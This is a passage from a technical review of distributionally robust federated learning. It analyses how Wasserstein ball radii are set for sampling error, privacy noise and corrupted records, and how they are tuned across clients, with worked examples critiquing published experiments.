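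The theory is of little use in this example. The first and last clients' average maturities are 0.85 apart, so δ is at least 0.85, and coverage through a single ball would need a radius at least that large. The bound on the slack is no more useful. Demand can be anything from 0 to 1, so every model has an error of at least 0.5 on some possible record, which makes L at least 1. The bound is therefore at least 0.85, although a model that always predicts 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25. The theorem also assumes that each client's distribution stays the same after training. If the distributions drift, the radii would have to grow by the size of the drift.

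The balls are probably also too small for coverage. If the last client's typical error is close to the overall one, its induced radius is about 0.035. A volume calculation shows that any 25 records are at least 0.035 from this client's true distribution, even counting only price and advertising, and a random sample would be farther away. The ratio between the penalties is more reasonable. At equal errors, a penalty of 5.6 gives about twice the induced radius of a penalty of 9.6, and the coverage rule would also roughly double the radius for a client with 1/24 as many records.

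### Do separate penalties help?

Liu and colleagues describe the lower error as consistent with a benefit from client-dependent robustness, which is fair, but it is also consistent with several other explanations.

The separate penalties were set by hand and average 7.33, or 6.16 when weighted by the deployment shares. Both averages are below the common penalty of 8, so the separate penalties impose stronger robustness overall. A common penalty of 6 or 7 might have done just as well. The sensitivity tests do not settle this, because they vary the size of the shift but not the penalties.

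The penalties also change the mixture weights. If altered records stay within their permitted range, a common penalty multiplies every client's squared error by the same factor, γ/(γ − s), so for a given model the adversary ranks the clients as in agnostic federated learning. With separate penalties, the last client's errors count 9% to 23% more than the first's, depending on the model. The last client supplies 60% of the deployment data, so giving it more weight should lower the reported error even if the larger ball gives no useful protection. BiDRO-FedAvg had the lowest error at every level of feature drift, including none, so protection against drift cannot fully explain its advantage.

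The difference of 0.0006 is also small compared with the variation between repetitions. Each method's standard deviation is about 0.0022, so if the ten runs per method were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.0010. However, both methods trained on the same data in each run, which removes some of the noise. If their errors had a correlation of 0.95, the standard error would be about 0.0002 and the difference would be convincing, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would be about 0.0007. Liu and colleagues report the standard deviation for each method but not for the paired differences. Incomplete training could also matter. In their convergence test, BiDRO-FedAvg's primal–dual gap, an upper limit on its distance from the optimum, was still 0.0090 after 6,561 steps.

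The conference version makes the claim harder to interpret. In it, Liu and colleagues fitted a linear regression with five clients holding 30, 40, 80, 150 and 300 records, and gave them penalties of 15, 10, 5, 4 and 2.5. The client with the fewest records therefore had the least robustness, the reverse of the market simulation. The first two clients also had systematic errors in their features, which was another reason to give them low penalties. Even so, over 20 runs the mean squared error was lower with separate penalties (0.00470) than with a common penalty of 5 (0.00569).

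This experiment favoured BiDRO-FL because the clients' shares of the test data came from its own final mixture weights, so the test emphasised the clients that its training had emphasised. The difference in penalties may also have had less effect than it would with an exact solution, because the adversary took only 30 steps of size 0.003, too few to reach its best move when the penalty is low. Near the true coefficients, it would move a record by about 0.28 times the model's error at a penalty of 2.5, and by about 0.23 times at a penalty of 5. An exact solution at 2.5 would push records to the edge of the permitted range, because the gain from moving them there is at least as large as the penalty for doing so.

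If separate penalties outperform a common one both when data-poor clients get the most robustness and when they get the least, the gain may not come from matching penalties to sample sizes. The simplest test would reassign the six penalties from the market simulation to the clients in reverse or random order. Their average would stay the same, so any loss of accuracy would have to come from the mismatch. A second test would tune the common penalty on the same validation data and with as many training runs as the separate penalties. Repeating both tests with fixed mixture weights would separate the effect of larger Wasserstein balls from that of favouring the last client.

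## Setting the radius for privacy noise and corrupted data

Liu and colleagues chose their penalties by hand. When clients know why their data differ from the true distribution, they may be able to calculate a radius instead. Clients that add random noise to protect privacy know exactly how much they added. Clients with faulty sensors or mistyped entries may know roughly how many records are wrong, though usually not which ones.

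### Noise added for privacy

Keeping records on the client does not fully protect them, because an attacker who sees the model updates can sometimes reconstruct a record or work out whether a particular person's data were in the training set. Local differential privacy limits this leakage by making each client add enough noise that its output would be almost as likely if a record were different. For any two records x and x′ and any set A of outputs,

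$$\Pr(\text{output}\in A\mid x)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\text{output}\in A\mid x')+\delta_0$$

where ε is the privacy budget and δ₀ is a small allowance for failure. Ignoring δ₀, a budget of 0.1 lets the two probabilities differ by about 11%, while a budget of 1 lets them differ by a factor of 2.7. A smaller budget gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Suppose a client adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of d features. Moving every noisy record back to its original position turns the noisy distribution into the clean one, and the average squared distance moved is s²d. The p = 2 Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is therefore at most s√d. With s = 0.1 and d = 100, this bound is 1.0.

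Farokhi (2020), in *Distributionally-Robust Machine Learning Using Locally Differentially-Private Data*, uses this argument to derive a radius from the privacy budget. The analysis covers a single data set with d features, each within a range of width R, and one label that receives no noise. With probability at least 1 − β, a p = 1 ball around the noisy records contains the clean distribution if

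$$\rho=\rho_n(\beta)+\frac{R\,d}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2(d+1)\log(1.25/\delta_0)}$$

The first term is the radius from the coverage rule. The second term covers the privacy noise, and halving the privacy budget doubles this term. The second term does not depend on the number of records, n, so collecting more records never brings the radius below it.

For ten features between 0 and 1, with ε = 1 and δ₀ = 0.01, the noise term is about 103. If the label also lies between 0 and 1, no two possible clean records are more than 3.3 apart. A ball with a radius of 3.3, about 3% of the noise term, would contain every distribution on that region if it were centered on any one of them, so the certificate is practically worthless.

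Part of the problem is that the formula is too cautious. Farokhi sets the noise according to the sum of the largest possible changes in the features, which is 10, but Gaussian noise only has to match their Euclidean length, √10. The formula also counts the label as noisy. Correcting both reduces the noise term to 31, which is still about ten times the diameter of the feature region. Reducing it to that diameter would take a budget of almost 10, which lets probabilities differ by a factor of more than 18,000. (The standard proof for Gaussian noise requires ε < 1, so even that budget may be too small.)

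Farokhi tested the method with linear regression on two data sets. One contains about 887,000 loans and was used to predict interest rates. The other is Adult, a set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Farokhi trained each model on 50 noisy records and used it to predict the clean outcomes of the rest. Regularisation improved predictions on both data sets. A second version, which limits the adversary to normal distributions with the same mean as the sample, sometimes did better than the general penalty.

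Adult has 14 features. If Farokhi used all of them, the noise in these tests had a standard deviation at least six times each feature's range, even at the largest privacy budget tested. Ordinary regression on records this noisy already gives the features almost no weight, so a model that predicts the same value for everyone would be a useful baseline.

### When the privacy radius is too large

The Wasserstein ball can increase error far more than the privacy noise does. Suppose there are 100 independent features with variance 1, and the outcome is the first feature plus an error with variance 0.25, as in the one-variable regression. The clients add noise with s = 0.1 to every feature. With many records, ordinary regression on the noisy data gives the first feature a weight of 0.99, and its error on clean data is 0.2501, close to the minimum of 0.25. Robust training with ρ = s√d = 1.0 sets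 every weight to zero because the radius is above the cut-off of 0.894, and the error on clean data rises to 1.25.

The Wasserstein ball is so harmful because it allows changes that the noise could not cause. The noise is spread evenly over 100 features, but the adversary can use the whole budget on the one feature that matters and shift it by ten times the noise's standard deviation.

Noise in the features also acts as a regulariser. In the one-variable regression, noise with standard deviation s raises the average squared error by s²θ², which penalises large slopes. With s = 0.5, ordinary training gives a slope of 0.8, already below the true value of 1, and a clean error of 0.29. Adding a ball with ρ = 0.5 shrinks the slope further, to 0.5, and raises the clean error to 0.50. With plenty of records, subtracting the known s²θ² from the loss would be better, because it restores the slope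 to 1.

The certificate may not need the noise term either. If the loss is convex in the features, as it is for linear and logistic regression, Jensen's inequality implies that zero-mean noise cannot lower the expected loss. An upper bound on the risk under the noisy distribution is then also an upper bound on the clean risk, so the radius only has to cover sampling error. Neural network losses are generally not convex in the features, so they may still need the noise term.

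### Privacy budgets for each client

*Distributionally Robust Federated Learning for Differentially Private Data* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to federated learning. Its method, RPFL, gives client i its own radius in each round k. The radius is a sampling term plus a noise term that grows with σ_{i,k}, the standard deviation of that client's noise. In the conference slides, the noise term has no factor for the number of features, so it may be too small for coverage when there are many features.

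The server also decides how much privacy each client gives up. It pays clients a fixed price per unit of ε, up to a spending limit per round and a maximum ε per client. A larger ε means less noise and a smaller radius, so the server in effect pays for smaller radii. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the noise that protects the trained local model, in which σ is roughly inversely proportional to both ε and the client's number of records. At the same ε, a client with 25 records would need about 24 times as much noise as a client with 600. In the market-demand simulation, the same difference in records only doubled the radius under the coverage rule.

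Heavy noise is harmful even without a Wasserstein ball. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) makes this point about deep networks, and the convergence bound of Shi and colleagues contains the factor 1 + dσ². With σ = 0.1 and d = 100, the noise doubles the bound.

Shi and colleagues tested RPFL on the Adult and loan data while attackers flipped labels or planted backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misclassify). They report that RPFL improved accuracy "by 3.39 times" over FedAvg and "0.76 times" over norm bounding, a defence that limits the size of each client's update. The second figure only makes sense as an increase of 76%. If the first is an increase of 339%, FedAvg's accuracy was at most 23%, so the large ratio mostly reflects how badly the attacks damaged FedAvg. RPFL also kept relatively high accuracy when 40% of clients were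 attackers. These results support RPFL as a defence against attacks but do not show that a radius calculated from the privacy noise is better than one chosen by tuning.

### Why a few outliers demand a large ball

Corrupted records cause a different problem because a few of them can lie very far from the rest. If 1% of the mass has to move a distance of 100 to return to its correct position, the p = 1 distance is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the p = 2 distance is √(0.01 × 100²) = 10. A ball that reaches the clean data needs a radius about that large, even if the other 99% of the records are uncorrupted.

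Suppose 1% of the readings in the one-variable regression are off by 100, half of them too high and half too low, while the outcomes are correct. The variance of the readings rises from 1 to 101, and ordinary training gives a slope of about 0.01 and a clean error of 1.23. A p = 2 ball with a radius of 10 contains the clean distribution, but training against it reduces the slope to exactly 0. Deleting the bad readings would restore the slope to 1.

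Robust training also makes the adversary move mostly the wrong records. The adversary moves readings in proportion to the model's errors, so at a slope of 1 the outliers, which produce more than 99% of the total squared error, also use more than 99% of the squared transport budget.

### A distance that can discard records

Wang, Yi and colleagues address this in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience*. Their method is DOR-FL in their own paper, but Liu and colleagues call it DRO-FL. It replaces the Wasserstein distance with an unbalanced one, which allows the weights of the training records to change before any mass moves:

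$$\mathrm{UW}(Q,\hat P)=\inf_{\bar P}\Big\{\,W_c(Q,\bar P)+b\;\mathrm{KL}(\bar P\,\Vert\,\hat P)\Big\}$$

W_c is the average transport cost, and P̄ is a reweighted version of the training data P̂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the weights have changed, and the extra parameter b sets how heavily those changes are penalized. An infinite b rules out reweighting and leaves only the transport cost. (The paper writes β for b, r for the radius and ρ for the penalty γ.)

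Discarding a share c of the records and scaling up the rest adds a penalty of b log(1/(1 − c)), however far away the discarded records are. For 1% of the records and b = 1, the penalty is 0.01, compared with a transport cost of 1 for moving them a distance of 100. The radius then only has to cover this penalty plus the transport cost between the clean records and the true distribution.

However, when reweighting uses little of the budget, the adversary can also use it to give outliers more weight. The budget needed to remove a 1% share of outliers is also enough to raise that share to about 2.7%, and the adversary would do this if the outliers have high losses. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract an outlier score h from the loss. The score is large for records that look suspicious given prior knowledge, such as the plausible range of a medical measurement.

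For a fixed penalty γ, the adversary's problem has the solution

$$\gamma b\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[e^{f(z,\theta)/(\gamma b)}\Big],\qquad f(z,\theta)=\sup_{z'}\big\{\ell(z',\theta)-h(z')-\gamma\,c(z,z')\big\}$$

so training weights each record by the exponential of its surrogate loss f divided by γb. With γb = 1, a record with f = 3 counts 20 times as much as one with f = 0. If the score lowers f by 5, to −2, the record counts only 0.14 times as much. Moving an outlier to a less suspicious place doesn't help the adversary much, because a long move has a high transport cost.

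### How DRO-FL sets its radius

DRO-FL uses one radius for the whole mixture of clients, and the adversary also chooses the mixture weights. As in WAFL, the user sets a penalty γ instead of the radius, but in DRO-FL the user also sets b. The induced radius is measured in an unbalanced distance. Wang and colleagues do not report γ or b for their experiments, so readers cannot work out which radii they used.

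Their guarantee for the induced radius parallels the one for BiDRO-FedAvg, but it applies to the loss minus the outlier score. Bounding the actual loss on clean data requires adding back the average score of the clean records, which is not always small. In their synthetic experiment, the score is a constant times the squared distance from an estimated mean. The five features each have a variance of 1 within every client, so the average score is at least five times that constant.

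### Results with corrupted records

The synthetic data come from three clients with 100, 200 and 500 records. Wang and colleagues multiplied 10% of the first client's records by 7, 5% of the second's by 8 and 10% of the third's by 9, and shifted the first feature of the remaining records by between 0.5 and 1. For the largest client, the corruption alone creates a p = 2 distance of roughly 10, more than ten times the size of the shift. The test data were clean. In a second experiment, they split the Adult data into three clients by race and gave high outlier scores to people with capital gains above $20,000 but a low recorded income.

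| Method | Accuracy on synthetic data (%) | Accuracy on Adult (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not reported | 83.1 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 61.5 | 81.7 |
| WAFL | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Group distributionally robust method | 74.5 | 79.5 |
| DRO-FL | 95.4 | 84.6 |

The gain on the synthetic data is large, but DRO-FL was the only method with information about what clean records look like. Its accuracy stayed high even when the estimated mean was off by five standard deviations, which is less surprising given how extreme the outliers were. A corrupted record from the largest client typically lies almost 40 units from the origin, so it is still far from the estimated mean when that estimate is off by 5. Outliers closer to the clean data would be a harder test.

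WAFL's accuracy on Adult is suspiciously low. About 76% of the test records have the low-income label, so WAFL was barely more accurate than a model that gives everyone that label. A very large γ would have made WAFL nearly the same as ordinary training, with an accuracy of around 83%. Wang and colleagues describe all the methods as optimally tuned, but WAFL's penalty was probably far too small, or its training failed. DRO-FL's 1.5-point lead over ordinary training is therefore more informative than its lead over WAFL.

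Neither experiment separates the effect of the unbalanced distance from that of the outlier score. The simplest check would be to delete the records with high scores and then run ordinary training or WAFL. If that worked equally well, the new distance would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues argue against deletion because a record that is abnormal for one client may be a valuable rare case for another. Shi (2023) argues in *Privacy-preserving and robust federated learning on noisy environment* that deleting mislabelled network traffic can also leave a device with too few records. Shi's method instead transforms those records to lie within a certified region around the clean data.

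A single outlier score for all clients does not fully answer the first objection. Someone with a low income might really have made a large capital gain by selling a house, and DRO-FL would give that record little weight whichever client held it. Ordinary robust training would probably give it more weight, because the model predicts it badly. The training data alone cannot show which treatment is right, because a rare but genuine record can look exactly like a recording error.

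## Tuning the radius when client data cannot be pooled

When neither the number of records nor a known source of error gives a usable radius, the alternative is to train models at several radii and compare them on held-out data. In federated learning the server can't see that data, so the clients have to evaluate the models themselves. Each extra radius also requires another federated training run.

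### A procedure for one shared radius

1. Agree on units. Each client sends the server the sum and the sum of squares of every feature, along with its number of records. The server works out an overall mean and standard deviation for each feature, and every client uses them to rescale its data. The clients also settle on the exponent p, the distance between records and the price κ of changing a label.
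2. Divide the clients into three groups, one for training, one for comparing radii and one for a final test. If there are very few clients, the training and validation groups can take turns, but the test clients must stay out until the end.
3. Choose a logarithmic grid, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Zero belongs on the grid because robust training may not help at all. If the largest value wins, extend the grid.
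4. Train one model at each radius, with the same starting model and the same number of rounds.
5. Send every model to the same validation clients. For each model, a client returns its total loss and its number of records.
6. Combine the losses and select a radius.
7. Test the selected model once on the third group of clients.

Gaps between the radii in the grid matter more than the number of radii. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* used 15 values from 0.000001 to 1 but none between 0.05 and 0.5, where several of the best radii in the one-variable regression lie.

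Averaging the losses over records gives most of the influence to clients with many records, while averaging over clients counts a phone with 20 records as much as one with 2,000. The better choice is the one that matches how people will use the model.

### Tuning a penalty instead

WAFL and BiDRO-FedAvg take a penalty γ, so their grid runs from large penalties, which give nearly ordinary training, down to small ones. Even spacing in γ does not give even spacing in the radius. In the one-variable regression, radii of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 correspond to penalties of 10.7, 5.7, 3.1, 1.7 and 0.46. Doubling the radius from 0.05 to 0.1 roughly halves the penalty, while doubling it from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the penalty to less than a third.

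After each run, the clients also measure the induced radius under the final model. It should rise as γ falls, as it did for Nguyen and colleagues. If it doesn't, the adversary's gradient ascent has probably stopped too early.

Doubling the number of ascent steps on the final model provides a further check. If the induced radius hardly changes, the measurement is probably sound. If it keeps growing, γ may be too small for the adversary's problem to have a single peak, and that model should be left out of the comparison. Training for longer does not fix an inaccurate adversary, since the adversary's error is a separate term in the convergence bound of Liu and colleagues and does not shrink with more training steps.

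If each client has its own penalty γ, it can compare its induced radius with a target. For small movements, the radius is inversely proportional to γ, so a client with a measured radius of 0.30 and a target of 0.15 should double its γ. Changing γ changes the model, so the clients have to train further and measure the radius again.

### What the validation data reward

Which radius gives the lowest error depends largely on the validation data. The table gives the one-variable model's average squared error at each radius on three kinds of validation data. The new clients' sensors read 0.3 too high, and the simulated shift adds 0.5 to every reading.

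| Radius ρ | Same clients, clean data | New clients | Simulated shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.340 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.251 | 0.336 | 0.488 |
| 0.1 | 0.253 | 0.334 | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 0.260 | 0.333 | 0.462 |
| 0.4 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| 0.8 | 0.694 | 0.704 | 0.722 |

The correct radius depends on the data used to select it. It is 0 for clean data, 0.2 for new clients, and 0.4 for the simulated shift.

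Testing on clean held-out records can show the benefit of robustness only against sampling error. This example has no sampling error, so any robustness appears unnecessary. With few records and many features, a positive radius can still perform better on clean data.

*FDR-SVM*, which trains a support vector machine with a ball around each client's data, gives some evidence of this preference for small radii. In its experiment with simulated data from industrial pumps, four clients held 400 training records between them, and each client had faults of a different severity. Accuracy generally improved as the clients' balls shrank, except that one of the algorithms used to train the model became less accurate at small radii when 15% of the training labels were wrong, probably because a small ball could not compensate for the wrong labels.

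Leaving out whole clients tests whether the model transfers to new ones, but the result depends on which clients are left out. A random selection tests transfer to more clients of the same kind. If a company plans to launch its product in another country, it would learn more by leaving out all the clients from one of its existing countries. If the clients are left out at random, the best radius should shrink as more clients are added to training.

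A radius tuned to one simulated shift may work poorly if the real shift is different. Suppose the clients choose a radius of 0.4 based on a simulated offset of 0.5, but the real offset is 0.3. The error is then 0.353, which is worse than the 0.340 of a model with no robustness. It is safer to simulate several plausible shifts of different sizes, including no shift, and weight the results by how likely each one seems. Adversarial attacks are easy to simulate, but they are a poor substitute for the shifts caused by worn sensors or changes in customers' habits.

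### The average client or the worst one

Suppose nine of ten validation clients have accurate sensors and the tenth client's sensors are offset by 0.5. A radius of 0.05 minimizes the mean error, while a radius of 0.4 minimizes the worst client's error. Increasing the radius from 0.05 to 0.4 lowers the tenth client's error by 0.038 but raises the error of each of the other nine by 0.047.

Tuning the radius for the worst client is the natural choice when a single bad failure is unacceptable, as it might be for a hospital. Tuning for the mean across clients makes more sense when errors do little harm and clients are interchangeable. Agnostic federated learning and BiDRO-FedAvg already train for the worst client, so tuning their radius for the mean would mix two aims.

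The worst client's performance is hard to measure. If 100 clients all have a true accuracy of 80% and 25 validation records each, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 58% by chance. Evaluating a random sample of ten clients would miss the truly worst of the 100 with 90% probability. The average accuracy of the worst tenth of clients is a steadier target, although estimating it also takes many clients.

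A client can also have the highest loss at every radius just because its outcomes are noisy, and it then determines the radius for everyone, like the noisy client in the two-client regression. Subtracting the loss of a model trained only on that client's data removes some of this unavoidable error if the client has enough records to train a decent model.

Many federated systems protect privacy with secure summation, which shows the server only the total across clients. The server can then calculate a mean but cannot find the worst client. One workaround is to define bands of loss in advance and have each client report a 1 for the band that contains its loss and a 0 for the others. The totals show how many clients have high losses without showing which ones.

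### Accepting a fixed loss of clean accuracy

When nobody can describe the likely shift, the clients can agree on how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose and choose the largest radius that stays within that limit. In the one-variable regression, a 5% rise in clean error puts the limit at 0.2625, and the largest radius on the grid that stays within it is 0.2. Under an offset of 0.5, this radius gives about three-quarters of the largest improvement that any radius on the grid can give.

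The rule works well here because the first small increases in the radius reduce clean accuracy the least and add the most protection. A hospital manager or product owner can also understand it, since "one point of accuracy" means more to most people than "a Wasserstein radius of 0.2".

The resulting radius depends on how much accuracy the clients will give up, so it may be much smaller or larger than the shift that actually occurs. The limit on that loss must also be large compared with the measurement error. If the clients can measure accuracy only to within a point, a limit of half a point makes the choice of radius mostly random.

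### How the number of runs grows

Tuning one radius for all clients requires one run per candidate. If three clients have separate radii, with 15 candidates each, there are 15³ = 3,375 combinations. The experiments in *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning* also had ten candidates for κ and six for a limit on how far the adversary could move the mixture weights. A full search over separate radii and both of these settings, with five-fold cross-validation, would take more than a million training runs. Using one shared radius would reduce this to 4,500, which is feasible for small linear models but not for a network trained on phones.

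Each robust run also takes extra computation. With WAFL's settings for colour photographs, a grid of 15 penalties would take roughly as much as 165 runs of FedAvg.

A common shortcut for giving each client its own radius is to set ρ_i = c/√n_i, where n_i is the client's number of records, and tune only c. With c = 1, a client with 25 records gets a radius of 0.2 and one with 600 gets 0.041. This assumes that the clients differ only in sampling error. If the client with 600 records has an ageing sensor, its data may be more likely to shift, but the formula still gives it the smaller radius.

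Adding a shared allowance s for later shift gives client i the radius ρ_i = s + c/√n_i. Trying six values each for s and c takes 36 runs. Because s is the same for every client, the ageing sensor still needs its own allowance.

### Noise from sampling clients

The server rarely receives results from every validation client. If accuracy varies between clients with a standard deviation of 10 points, the mean over ten sampled clients has a standard error of 10/√10, or about 3 points, which is often larger than the difference in mean accuracy between neighbouring radii.

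Using the same ten clients for every radius makes comparisons between radii much more precise, because a difficult client lowers the scores at every radius. If a client's accuracies at two neighbouring radii have a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of the difference is 1 point, compared with 4.5 points if each radius had a separate sample of ten clients. Using the same 100 clients for every radius reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points.

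Noise also inflates the score of the selected radius. If 15 radii are equally good and the server evaluates each one on its own sample of ten clients, the best score will be about 5.5 points too high. The final test therefore needs clients that took no part in the selection.

### Evidence from federated tuning studies

Research on federated tuning has mostly covered settings such as learning rates and batch sizes. None of the studies discussed here tunes a Wasserstein radius, and a literature search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that adapts one during federated training. The studies do show how well the server can compare candidate settings when it receives results from only a few clients at a time.

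*Federated Hyperparameter Tuning* (Khodak, Tu and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways to tune hyperparameters within a fixed number of communication rounds. Random search trains a few randomly chosen configurations in full. Successive halving starts with more configurations, trains them all briefly, keeps the best third and repeats. FedEx, the method introduced in the paper, tunes the clients' local settings during a single training run. Each client draws one of several configurations at random, trains with it and returns a validation loss. The server then makes configurations with low losses more likely to be drawn.

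The total budget was 4,000 rounds for a text task and for CIFAR-10, with at most 800 rounds per configuration, so random search could complete only about five full runs. For handwritten characters (FEMNIST), the total was 2,000 rounds, with at most 200 per configuration. The table gives the shared model's test error in per cent. Clients had different data in the first two tasks and similar data in the third.

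| Tuning method | Shakespeare text | Handwritten characters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 64.4 | 23.0 | 30.5 |
| Successive halving | 46.8 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| Successive halving with FedEx | 45.2 | 19.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping poor configurations early. FedEx reduces the error by another 0.8 to 1.6 points, but each result varied by more than that between runs, and there were only three runs. Khodak and colleagues tried to reduce the noise by including validation results from earlier rounds, but this made no significant difference.

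Both methods would need care if used to tune a radius. Robust models may learn more slowly, so successive halving could discard a large radius before its benefit appears. FedEx can in principle tune γ, because γ affects only the clients' local steps. But all its configurations share one model, so the validation loss reflects only a few local steps at a given γ rather than a full run of robust training. On clean data, FedEx would usually select the penalty γ that gives the least robustness.

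Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, measured how much noisy evaluation harms the final choice of hyperparameters. They used two image tasks and two text tasks, with between 100 and about 10,000 validation clients, none of which took part in training. For each task, they trained 128 configurations of five optimiser settings. They then ran random search by repeatedly drawing 16 of these configurations and picking the one that did best on a limited sample of validation clients.

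Using small samples of validation clients raised the median error of the selected model by up to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on the other tasks. About 100 clients gave nearly the same result as all of them. Sampling hurt selection more when the clients' data differed, but those differences had no effect when every validation client was included. The errors were measured on all validation clients, including those used to choose the configuration, so they may be slightly optimistic.

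Biased samples were much worse. When Kuo and colleagues made clients more likely to respond when the model already worked well for them, the selected CIFAR-10 model could have a 90% error rate, no better than guessing among the ten classes. Some configurations made no errors on a few clients and failed on nearly all the others. A similar bias would distort the choice of a radius, because the clients that most need robustness would be the least likely to report.

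They also found that public data on the server could replace noisy client evaluations. Settings tuned on one of the two image tasks often worked on the other, as did settings tuned on one of the two text tasks, but settings tuned on a badly matched task could do worse than randomly chosen ones. A radius is probably harder to transfer than a learning rate because it depends on the number of records, the scale of the features and the differences between clients, all of which may differ in public data.

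### When the evaluations must be private

A validation loss can reveal something about a client's records, so the server may have to add noise to it. Kuo and colleagues used a simple method in which M evaluations on |S| clients share a privacy budget ε. Each average accuracy receives random noise with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,M}{\varepsilon\,|S|}$$

For 15 radii, 100 clients and ε = 1, this is 0.21, or 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,100 clients. In their experiments, tuning with a budget of 1 and fewer than 1% of clients did about as well as choosing at random. With a budget of 0.1, random search often failed on CIFAR-10 even when all 100 validation clients took part.

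On every task, the best method without noise was either Hyperband, which repeatedly discards weak candidates, or a variant of it. That method became the worst when the server sampled 1% of clients and added privacy noise. Such methods make many quick comparisons, and each comparison uses part of the privacy budget. A short grid with one careful evaluation per candidate is probably better for choosing a radius.

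*DP-Hype* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) replaces the server's evaluations with a vote. Each client trains a model with every candidate setting and votes for the few settings that work best on its own data. Secure summation adds up the votes and the noise, so the server sees only noisy totals. The privacy loss does not depend on the number of candidates, and the local training runs need no privacy noise because their results stay with the client.

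Having clients train alone and vote on a value should work better for a learning rate than for a radius. A single client has more sampling error than the whole group, so it will tend to vote for a larger radius. If the ideal radius shrinks as n^(−1/2), each of 100 equal clients would vote for a radius ten times too large for the shared model. Each client also sees no data from the others, so its vote cannot reflect differences between clients or later shifts. Correcting the radius for sample size would fix only the error that comes from sampling.

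*Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) describes a private selection method for data held in one place. Its privacy budget grows only logarithmically with the number of repetitions, so 3,375 combinations of radii would need about three times the budget needed for 15. Liebenow and colleagues object that this type of method assumes an attacker sees only the final choice, whereas in federated learning the intermediate results are visible too. The method also would not reduce the number of training runs.

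Comparisons between methods should account for tuning. In its experiments on private fine-tuning of language models, *DP-LAC* (2026) gives methods that need private tuning a third of the privacy budget for each run, so that the total including tuning stays about the same. A robust method with a tuned radius should have its per-run budget reduced in the same way when it is compared with a method that needs no tuning.

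Even large systems may do little tuning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) tested only one configuration for each of its models for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, and calls for more experiments. It suggests letting the server's program try different configurations and stop the poor ones early, so that an operator doesn't have to launch each run. *Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* combines privacy with a separate ball for every client. Its radii would be especially hard to tune this way because the number of combinations grows with the number of clients and every evaluation is noisy.
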